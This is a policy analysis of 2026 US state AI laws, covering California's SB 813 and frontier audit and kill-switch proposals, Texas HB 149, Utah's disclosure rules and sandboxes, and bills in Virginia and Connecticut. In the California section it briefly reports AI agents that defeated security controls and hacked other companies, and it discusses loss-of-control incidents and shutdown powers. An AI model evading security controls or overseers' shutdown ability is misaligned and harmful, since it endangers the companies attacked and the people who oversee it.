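On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for designating independent verification organisations to assess the risks of AI models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the legislative record, confirms that it became law that day as Chapter 179. The first version would have let private bodies certify models and given developers a legal advantage in return, as BillTrack50 summarised it. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, drops both. (GovBuddy's own summary still describes a state AI commission, which is not in the final text either.)

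Under the law as signed, the Government Operations Agency sets the criteria for designation. A verifier may charge the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under these standards is relevant but not conclusive. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

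Nine days later Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It moved the deadline for SB 813's criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and told the agency to complete its work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. It also asked for recommendations on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file;
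- requiring a "kill switch" to shut down frontier models, and regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include more losses of control.

Neither the order nor the recommendations that followed on 18 November imposed duties on companies. The recommendations went beyond the four questions. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The table compares the recommendations with the vetoed bill and current law.

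| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California law now | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Company writes its own plan | Company writes and publishes its own framework | State sets baseline standards |
| Outside audits | Required every year | Voluntary | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Emergency shutdown | Company must be able to do it | No duty | Company must be able to do it, and the state may order it |
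| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 48 hours for critical incidents |
| AI that designs AI | No specific limit | No specific limit | State may cap it |

The effectiveness of compulsory audits would depend on the auditors' independence. Rif Saurous, of the nonprofit model evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports the remark and says the experts suggested licensing auditors and considering whether state officials should assign them. Assignment would address the problem more directly than licensing, because an auditor could be strict without risking its next contract. The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result does not remove that risk.

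### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, so it also requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The main differences are a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services whose regular work will include overseeing frontier developers. California sends its incident reports to an emergency agency. Neither state requires outside audits.

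Illinois requires independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the other two. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits start in 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. The public may learn little from this summary, but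 an auditor will have examined how the company handles its models' risks. Since a developer will usually offer the same model in every state, an audit for Illinois could also benefit people elsewhere.

### Why these duties grew while Colorado's shrank

The number of companies affected is probably the most important difference. The frontier laws place their main duties on a handful of very large developers, while Colorado's 2024 Act applied to hospitals, banks, landlords, schools and many other employers. California's legislature considered both kinds of law in the same month. The Senate gave SB 813 its final approval on 30 August 2026 by 37 votes to none, according to GovBuddy, and let AB 1018 die a day or so later. Californian politics in general cannot explain why the two bills fared differently. But SB 813 does not require developers to do anything, so its unanimous vote is weaker evidence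 of support for binding duties than it might seem.

Industry was also less united against frontier laws. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) reports that SB 1047 had split Silicon Valley, and that by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would commit to third-party monitoring. Large developers have commercial reasons to accept such rules, since they already do some of the work and would rather follow similar laws than conflicting ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard. Industry did not split in the same way over automated decisions, because technology companies and the businesses that buy their tools both had reasons to object.

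Newsom's order also cites recent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that defeated security controls and hacked other companies. These incidents explain the order well, but they do not explain the earlier legislation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law in 2025, SB 813 had been moving through California's legislature since that year, and Illinois legislators had sent their bill to Pritzker by 26 June 2026, before the summer's attacks became public. The incidents do seem to have changed Newsom's view of compulsory audits and shutdown powers, which he had rejected two years earlier.

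Newsom's political ambition may have played a part. CalMatters describes him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and unions had told him their support would depend on his record on AI. But that pressure has more to do with the workplace bills than with frontier safety, and it cannot explain what New York and Illinois did.

The two tracks also started from different places. Colorado began with a duty of care and yearly assessments, then removed them. California's frontier equivalent, SB 1047, never became law, so SB 53 could only add to what existed. Compared with what SB 1047 proposed, though, California's frontier duties first shrank and have not yet returned to that scope. As of early December 2026, no state has a frontier audit requirement in force.

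The legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". A shutdown power would go well beyond disclosure, and a vote on it would test whether large developers still accept regulation when the state can stop their models from running.

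## Bans on intentional harm and limited disclosure: Texas and Utah

Texas began with a bill much like Colorado's 2024 Act but enacted a law that mainly prohibits using AI for harmful purposes. Utah requires businesses to tell people in some situations that they are talking to AI, and lets a state office relax other rules so companies can test new products. Neither approach requires lenders or employers to check their software for bias.

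### The first Texas bill

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced *H.B. No. 1709* in the Texas Legislature in December 2024. The bill contained most of what Colorado had just enacted, including the duty of care, yearly impact assessments, reports of discrimination to the state and a right to appeal. It was stricter in some ways. It covered 13 kinds of decision, including parole, utilities and transport, and would have required deployers to stop using a system immediately if they had reason to know that it broke the rules.

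But the bill would have covered fewer companies and tools. It exempted all small businesses, and it counted an AI output as a "substantial factor" only if the output weighed more heavily than any other factor. A CV score worth 20% of an applicant's marks would not have met that test, though it would have met Colorado's. The law firm Mitchell Williams still found the bill too vague, because its definitions of "substantial factor" and "consequential decision" relied on each other, and warned of high compliance costs for insurers.

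HB 1709 died without a floor vote. Capriglione had already filed a replacement, HB 149, on 14 March 2025, according to *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. HB 149 passed the House 146 to 3 and the Senate 31 to 0. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Subject | HB 1709 (never enacted) | HB 149 (in force) |
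|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Ban on intentional discrimination |
| Checks by deployers | Risk policy and yearly impact assessment | None |
| Telling people about AI | Any high-risk system that interacts with consumers | Government agencies and health-care providers |
| Explanation and appeal | For decisions that harm health, safety or basic rights | None |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
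| Cure period | 30 days | 60 days |
| State AI council | Could make rules | Can only advise |

### What HB 149 prohibits

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans five uses of AI by private companies as well as by government. Nobody may develop or deploy a system:

- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime;
- with the sole intent of restricting someone's constitutional rights;
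- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class.

The law also bans developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes, or one intended to hold sexual conversations while posing as a child.

The first bill banned any system "capable of producing" illegal sexual images, whatever the developer intended. That could have included most general-purpose image generators. HB 149 avoids this problem by requiring intent, since a company that builds an ordinary image generator does not intend the illegal pictures some users make with it. This is the best argument for an intent standard. A company can usually tell whether it has a forbidden purpose, and if it has none, it needs to do very little. *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025), published by Littler,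 a law firm that advises employers, notes that most of the compliance burden falls on government bodies.

The words "sole intent" narrow the ban more than this argument requires. The maker of an app that removes clothing from photographs could claim that it also intended the app for consenting adults, and the ban might not apply if the app had even one lawful purpose.

The ban on discrimination also overlaps with existing Texas law, which Fisher Phillips points out already prohibited intentional discrimination. HB 149 does give the attorney general a new way to enforce that prohibition, and it applies to the developer of a tool as well as the company that uses it.

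### A lender's model that nobody meant to be biased

Suppose an online lender uses a model to decide who gets a personal loan, and it approves 80% of white applicants but 50% of Black applicants. The model was trained on past borrowers' repayments and gives lower scores to people with short credit histories, which are more common among this lender's Black applicants. Nobody at the lender intended this disparity.

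The lender has probably not broken HB 149. Under the Act, disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The approval rates don't show why somebody built or used the model, and the lender has an explanation that does not involve race. The attorney general would need more evidence, such as an email in which a manager chose credit history because it would keep Black applicants out. Ackie and colleagues correctly describe the Act as eliminating disparate impact as a theory of discrimination, but the phrase "by itself" still allows the gap in approval rates to be used as evidence of intent.

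The outcome is less clear if the lender discovers the gap and keeps the model anyway. In constitutional cases, US courts have required proof that officials acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts interpret HB 149 the same way, the law would allow the lender to keep the model because it is profitable.

The Act treats a federally insured bank as compliant if the bank follows all federal and state banking laws. It also exempts insurers in their insurance business if they are subject to other laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices.

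The rejected borrowers may have a claim under other discrimination laws, which HB 149 leaves in place. But Fisher Phillips notes that HB 149's disparate-impact clause is in line with an executive order from President Trump telling federal agencies to narrow their use of that theory. Borrowers may therefore get less help from federal regulators as well.

The Texas Legislature knew that AI could do harm without anyone intending it, since its *Bill Analysis* for HB 149 cites testimony that unchecked systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias. There is a reasonable case against fining a company up to $200,000 for a result it neither wanted nor knew about, but that case is weaker against requiring the company to check for such results, as HB 1709 would have done.

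### Duties on government and health care

Texas agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI, even if it is obvious. Health-care providers must do the same for patients by the day treatment starts, except in an emergency. The health-care requirement is the Act's main notice duty on private organisations.

Government bodies also may not use AI for social scoring, meaning ratings based on behaviour or personal traits that lead to unjustified treatment or violate someone's rights. They may not use AI to identify people without their consent from biometric data or images gathered online, if doing so would infringe their rights. These two bans do not apply to state universities and hospital districts, because the law does not count them as governmental entities.

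An agency may skip any duty to act for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated money. It must then report this in its next budget request, with an estimate of the cost. The prohibitions apply regardless of funding, since obeying them requires no action.

### Complaints, cure and penalties

Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149, although a licensing agency can add a fine or suspend a licence after a court has found a violation. An investigation normally starts with a complaint submitted through the attorney general's website. The office can then demand a description of the system, its data, its known limitations and how the company measures the system's performance.

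This is a serious weakness in discrimination cases. The rejected borrower has no right under HB 149 to learn that a model assessed her, so she has little reason to file a complaint. Even if she filed one, a high-level description of the system might not reveal anyone's intent. The attorney general can ask for other documents that an investigation reasonably requires, and would probably need internal emails to prove a case.

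If the office finds a violation, it must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. It cannot sue if the company fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its policies in that time. Unlike Colorado's cure provision, this one has no end date and covers even knowing and repeated violations. Since most of the Texas bans require intent, the provision mainly lets companies that meant to do harm stop without paying a penalty.

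The civil penalties are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation that the company leaves uncured, or for breaking the written statement it gave about a cure;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court finds incurable;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

If the lender had deliberately excluded Black borrowers and continued for 30 days after the cure period, the daily penalties alone would total between $60,000 and $1.2 million, and none of this money would go to the borrowers.

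A company is also not liable if it discovers its violation through testing or outside feedback, or through an internal review if it follows a recognised risk framework. This gives companies some reason to test, though a lender whose model is accidentally biased has little need for the defence. The Act also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care. The phrase is probably left over from HB 1709.

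Enforcement is hard to judge from outside. The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to put the complaint form online. The Act does not require the office to publish complaints or cures, so a company that corrects a violation within 60 days may never appear in a public record.

Texas legislators have not had a regular session in which to revise the Act, because they hold one only in odd-numbered years, and the next begins on 12 January 2027. In a statement filed with the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Abbott wrote that if federal law eventually barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding.

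### When Utah businesses must disclose AI

In 2024 Utah became the first state to pass a law specifically on generative AI, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The AI Policy Act, SB 149, required people in licensed occupations, such as nurses and accountants, to tell clients at the outset when they were dealing with generative AI. Other businesses had to disclose it only if someone asked.

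The Act also prevented companies from defending themselves by arguing that AI made a statement. For example, a shop cannot use that defense if its chatbot gives a customer false information about a refund. This may protect consumers more than the disclosure rule does, because the state's existing consumer law applies in full to any statement a chatbot makes to a customer.

The legislature narrowed the disclosure rule a year later. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* reports that Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored both the original Act and the change, thought the first version covered many businesses whose AI posed little risk. Under SB 226, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), licensed professionals must disclose their use of AI without being asked only when the AI collects sensitive data, such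 as health or financial records, or gives personal advice that someone might rely on for a significant decision. An accountant whose chatbot books appointments no longer has to volunteer that it is AI, but must do so before it gives financial advice.

Other businesses still have to answer truthfully if a customer asks whether they are talking to AI, but the question must be "clear and unambiguous". "Is anyone there?" might not qualify. A safe harbour protects a business from enforcement if its chatbot identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it. Without that protection, Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine the business up to $2,500 per violation.

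A third law, HB 452, covers chatbots that offer something like therapy. They must disclose that they are AI before a user starts using them. Suppliers may not sell users' health information or use what people type to target advertisements at them. A supplier that keeps and follows a detailed written safety policy has a defence against some claims.

These rules are easy to follow, since a business can satisfy most of them with a line of text, and they work well against deception. Someone who confides in a chatbot should know that it is not a therapist. The rules offer much less protection against bad decisions. Utah's definition of generative AI covers only systems designed to simulate conversation, so a lender whose model only scores applications owes no disclosure under SB 226. If a chatbot told a borrower that her application had been refused, she could ask whether it was human, but the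 law would not entitle her to a reason, or to the correction and review that Colorado's 2026 Act provides.

### Learning by trial

Both states also have a regulatory sandbox. In Texas, a company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licences it would normally need, if the Department of Information Resources and the relevant regulator approve. The company must report every quarter, and the state cannot waive HB 149's prohibitions.

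Utah negotiates separate terms with each company through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the 2024 Act created. According to National Law Review, early agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

The best-documented trial began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A patient pays $4, and if the system approves the renewal, it sends the prescription straight to a pharmacy. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system works alone, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

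The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term and relaxes only the rules it lists. Injured patients can still sue. Doctronic must tell users they are dealing with AI and explain how to complain to the state. It must also report each month how many requests the system accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed with it. The office can end the trial at any time for any reason.

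Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That is encouraging, but agreement on treatment plans does not show that renewals are safe. Even if the same rate applied to renewals, a physician would have disagreed with about 100 out of 10,000, and a 10% sample would include about ten of those.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the trial only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and other drugs, and recommended suspending the trial immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce noted in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

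The state did not suspend the trial. It was still running on 6 May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. Ideally, the office would have settled this basic safety question with the board before the launch. But because of the trial, officials had to answer it for a specific product, and they had monthly data to check their answer against.

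By October, Utah had moved on to letting AI issue new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a trial in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. Under the agreement, Nolla's terms of service cannot limit its liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

### HB 286 and the White House

Utah's legislature expanded the sandbox in 2026 through HB 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments*. The bill requires the office to audit each trial regularly and allows two 12-month extensions instead of one, so a trial can now last three years. It also lets the office and a regulator agree with a company on how an unclear law applies to the company's product. The office must consult the relevant agencies, but consulting outside experts is optional, so the bill resolves only part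 of the medical board's complaint.

Other new laws dealt with the origin of digital content, people's identities in AI-altered media and health insurers' use of AI in approving treatment. The session's most ambitious AI bill, HB 286 by the Republican Doug Fiefia, failed. It would have given Utah a frontier-developer law similar to California's SB 53. The January version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), shared SB 53's main duties but also required the largest developers to have a child protection plan for any of their chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Its maximum penalties matched those Illinois later adopted.

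A Utah House committee unanimously supported HB 286. Then, on 12 February, the White House called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reports that the memo went to Cullimore, the Senate majority leader. Days later the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote.

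The memo gave no reasons. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) notes that Trump's December 2025 executive order had suggested that state child-safety laws might be exempt from federal preemption. HB 286 covered both child safety and catastrophic risk, so it may have fallen only partly within that exception. But the two parts were separable and the sponsor could have dropped one, so the bill was not obviously unfixable.

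*As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Schultz gave his own reason, objecting to states "telling the federal government" what to do on national security. His objection does not fit the January text well, because that text placed its duties on companies, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let developers withhold information for national security reasons. Given the unanimous committee vote and the timing, the White House probably stopped the bill.

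AI bills in Utah can also fail for reasons other than White House opposition. Schultz promised that the House would "for sure" advance Fiefia's other proposal, HB 438, which would have required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that the chatbots were not human. The House passed it 68–1, but the Senate did not approve it before the session ended.

Legislators will soon have to decide whether to keep the AI office. Its statute was due to expire in May 2025, but SB 332 extended it to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Without another extension, the office would close before Nolla's 12-month trial ends.

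## Virginia and Connecticut: two legislatures that took up Colorado's model

Texas abandoned its Colorado-style bill before a floor vote. Virginia's legislature passed one in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's Senate passed one in both 2024 and 2025, and the state then enacted a very different law in 2026. The sponsors of the Connecticut and Colorado bills had worked on them together, so Connecticut's was not really a copy of Colorado's.

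### The legislators' working group

Before the 2024 legislative sessions, James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, told a conference that he had been discussing AI with the Future of Privacy Forum and an informal group of lawmakers from around the country (IAPP, *What's next for US state-level AI legislation*). The group became the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which by October 2024 had over 200 members from both parties and more than 45 states (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

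The Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes the Forum as a neutral facilitator and says lawmakers set the agenda. But in a review of state bills from 2023 and 2024, the Forum also reported engaging directly with policymakers on many proposals, so it may have had some influence on the drafting.

In *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter published by IAPP, Kawasaki, Hughes and other members of the group set out plans for the 2025 sessions. The signatories included Maroney, Colorado's Robert Rodriguez and California's Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, each of whom sponsored a broad bill on automated decisions. They promised draft model bills by the beginning of January, but added that one member's draft did not imply anyone else's endorsement. The Forum had stopped coordinating the group by 25 February 2025. AI CERTs, a certification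 company's website, reports that a technology policy centre at Princeton University took over and that Maroney leads a steering committee.

The three states' bills plainly have common origins, although it is unclear which parts of the matching 2024 bills came from Maroney and which from Rodriguez. Connecticut's 2025 bill, in the text published by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025), did not treat an AI system's continued learning after a company starts using it as a new modification if the deployer had planned for it in the first impact assessment. Virginia's bill and Colorado's 2024 Act contained the same exception in almost the same words. Three legislatures are unlikely to have written such a technical exception independently.

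### How Virginia's bill differed from Colorado's

Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat and former technology lawyer, sponsored House Bill 2094. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), kept the main parts of Colorado's 2024 Act, including the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments. It would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

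Virginia's bill differed most from Colorado's 2024 Act in its test for a system's role in a decision. The Act covered an output that assisted a decision and could have changed it. Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law* explains that the bill applied only when AI was the "principal basis" for a decision, which it defined as using the output without human review or "meaningful consideration by a human".

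The hospital chain's software would have met this test if it rejected everyone who scored below 70, but not if a recruiter read each CV along with the score. The wording is ambiguous about a recruiter who only approves the list of rejections, because he has reviewed the output without giving it meaningful consideration. A company could have argued that this approval was enough to keep its software outside the bill.

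It is also unclear whether the bill protected job applicants. Its list of consequential decisions included access to employment, but its definition of "consumer" excluded people acting in an employment context. Ogletree Deakins concluded that the bill potentially covered hiring.

The bill covered nine kinds of decisions. It left out essential government services, which Colorado had included, and added decisions about marital status and about release from prison or court supervision. Those additions would have had little effect, because government bodies make nearly all such decisions and the bill did not apply to them.

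Virginia's bill also excluded more technology. It covered only machine learning, and it excluded systems intended for a "preparatory task" before an assessment, an exclusion that the seller of a CV-ranking tool might have tried to claim. Unlike in Colorado, a listed technology such as a spreadsheet would have stayed excluded even if it was a substantial factor in a decision.

The bill exempted insurers if state regulators already supervised them for unfair discrimination, and it counted banks as compliant if their regulators had published rules or guidance on high-risk AI. The health-care exemption was broader, covering any developer or deployer that "facilitates or engages in the provision of telehealth services". Read literally, this would have exempted the hospital chain from the whole bill, even in hiring, if it offered video appointments. A court might have rejected that reading, because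 the bill required courts to interpret exemptions narrowly and companies to prove that they qualified.

People rejected by a system would have had fewer rights than in Colorado. They could have received reasons, corrected their data and appealed only if the decision used personal data they had not supplied themselves. The woman with a gap in her employment had submitted her own CV, so she would have had none of these rights if the tool used nothing else.

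The bill dropped Colorado's yearly review for discrimination and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. Its final text required deployers to make available a summary of how they managed discrimination risks, although *Victory in Virginia*, an article published before the veto, quotes Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying that the bill did not require public disclosures.

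Virginia's bill set a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the violation was wilful, compared with Colorado's maximum of $20,000. The attorney general could first give the company 45 days to fix the problem. The bill would have gone further than Colorado's in one area, by requiring developers of high-risk generative systems to make their synthetic content detectable.

### Youngkin's veto

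The bill passed on party lines, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. His *Governor's Veto* (2025) argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and other subjects already protected consumers. He objected that the bill's "rigid framework" did not allow for how fast AI was changing, and that it would especially burden small firms without large compliance departments. He also predicted that the state would lose jobs and investment, but did not estimate how much.

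The objection about small firms had some force, because Virginia's bill lacked the partial exemption that Colorado gave deployers with fewer than 50 employees. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto, it similarly complained that nobody had properly analysed the effect on smaller businesses. The claim that the bill's framework was rigid is weaker. The bill presumed that a system met its requirements if it followed the latest version of the NIST framework or another recognised standard, so the details could have changed without new legislation.

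Maldonado replied that the bill would have ensured that AI could not be used to discriminate in housing, health care and other areas, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). Her claim overstates the bill's effect, since the bill required only reasonable care and excluded most decisions in which a person played a real part. She had offered to keep improving the bill before it took effect, and said she would try again.

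Consumer groups criticized the bill. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said its shortcomings would have let many companies evade it, and EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called it "almost meaningless in practice". Maldonado had tried to accommodate both sides, but the exemptions that made the bill easier for business to accept lost her the support of groups that wanted regulation and did not win over the bill's business opponents. The House of Delegates sustained the veto on 2 April, according to Plural (2025).

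### Virginia under a new governor

Democrats won full control of the state government in November 2025. In an interview for Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2025), Maldonado said she would bring back a narrower version of her bill for health care. Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, took office in January 2026, so Youngkin's veto was no longer an obstacle.

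But the 2026 session produced no law like HB 2094 on automated decisions. One bill took a more direct approach and would have prohibited relying on an automated system that produced an unlawful disparate impact in areas such as credit and housing. It failed in the House on 18 February, according to LegiList's *HB 999* (2026).

Most AI bills had to pass through a House committee chaired by Cliff Hayes, also a Democrat. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reports that Hayes applied three tests. A bill could not conflict with the state's privacy law, cost the state a significant amount or put federal broadband money at risk.

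The third test was a response to President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia was allocated close to $1.5 billion in total. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) reports that more than $800 million of this was at risk, because the order applied only to money left over after the state had paid for its internet connections.

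The committee postponed several bills to 2027, including two on companion chatbots and one by Senator Saddam Salim that would have barred health insurers from relying on AI alone to decide claims. Maldonado had thought her chatbot bill was fairly safe because Trump's order made an exception for child safety, but she noted that the White House had just opposed Utah's HB 286 despite that exception.

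It is hard to say how many of these bills would have passed without the threat. In February, Salim told VPM News that the concerns about funding were real. By spring he called the order a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly, and said he did not believe his bills would have affected the money. Hayes gave another reason for delay, which was that he thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound. Spanberger's office said it was working with sponsors to account for the broadband risk and her goal of making Virginia the top state for business, so the new governor was not pressing for a broad law either.

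The measures that did pass mostly called for study or guidance. Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills* (2026) lists new laws on AI guidance for schools and on a study of independent organisations that could verify AI models. Legislators also voted unanimously for an AI safety advisory board and for programmes against AI fraud.

Connecticut faced the same executive order that spring and passed a much larger law, so the order did not make state legislation impossible. But Virginia had more to lose, because Connecticut's whole broadband allocation was about a tenth as large.

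### Two attempts at SB 2 in Connecticut

The main obstacle in Connecticut was Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat. Maroney's first version of Senate Bill 2 passed the Senate in April 2024, but Lamont threatened to veto it and the House never voted on it.

Maroney tried again in 2025 with SB 2. The version that reached the Senate floor required impact assessments and a yearly check of each system for algorithmic discrimination, according to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025). It also required developers of general-purpose models to give deployers the information needed for impact assessments, a subject Rodriguez had dropped from his bill. The Senate passed SB 2, but the bill failed after Lamont threatened another veto because he thought it could hamper innovation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

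Lamont's concerns were similar to Governor Polis's in Colorado, but Lamont made his threats before the House voted, so Connecticut never had a law to repeal.

Some of the same ideas became law anyway in June 2025, when SB 1295 amended Connecticut's privacy act. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year*, people have been able to opt out of profiling used for "any" automated decision with significant effects since 1 July 2026, whereas the old right covered only "solely" automated ones. Where feasible, they can also question the result and learn the reason for it. Companies that do certain kinds of profiling have had to carry out impact assessments since 1 August 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Connecticut Overhauls Its Data Privacy Act*.

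These rights do little to help job applicants because the privacy act excludes people acting in an employment context. Employment was therefore an obvious subject for the next bill.

### What Public Act 26-15 requires

The 2026 bill, SB 5, passed the Senate on 21 April and the House on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act Concerning Online Safety (Substitute Senate Bill No. 5)*. Lamont signed it on 27 May, 13 days after Polis signed Colorado's replacement. It became Public Act 26-15, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which has 39 sections and covers subjects that most states would put in separate bills.

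**Employment decisions.** The act covers software that "meaningfully alters" a decision to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, or to select them for training. It excludes decisions about scheduling and productivity monitoring. From 1 October 2027, an employer that uses such a tool must give each applicant or employee a written notice before the decision. The notice must state:

- that the employer is using the tool, and the tool's trade name;
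- the tool's purpose and the nature of the decision;
- the categories of personal data it will analyse, and how it will assess them;
- where the data came from;
- how to contact the employer.

Developers must supply the information that employers need for these notices, and may agree by contract to send the notices themselves. A developer or employer may withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so and gives the basis. People must be told when they are interacting with such a tool, unless that is obvious.

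The act does not require an explanation after a rejection, a chance to correct data or a human review. The woman with a gap in her employment might learn beforehand that the tool would assess her work history, and perhaps that it penalised gaps. But if the chain then rejected her, it would not have to tell her how the score had affected the decision.

The act also amends Connecticut's employment discrimination law. Since 1 October 2026, employers have not been able to cite their use of an automated tool as a defense against certain discrimination claims. The state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. An employer that found a gap between men's and women's pass rates and ignored it could therefore be worse off than one that fixed it.

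**Companion chatbots.** From 1 January 2027, an operator must have a way to detect when a user expresses a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and must refer that user to help. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. If a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must either display a notice constantly or repeat it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

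The rules for minors go beyond disclosure and also restrict how a chatbot is designed to keep its users. An operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 must have measures to prevent romantic or sexual interactions, excessive praise, and simulated loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave.

**Frontier developers.** The act protects employees of frontier developers, which it defines using the same thresholds as California's SB 53. A developer may not retaliate against safety staff who reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel. Connecticut did not adopt SB 53's other duties. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, but the attorney general can also ask a court to order compliance.

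**Synthetic content.** Since 1 October 2026, providers of image, audio and video generators with more than a million monthly users have had to attach provenance data, which helps people check whether AI made or altered a file. Providers must make this data hard to remove, as far as is commercially and technically reasonable. The rule does not cover text.

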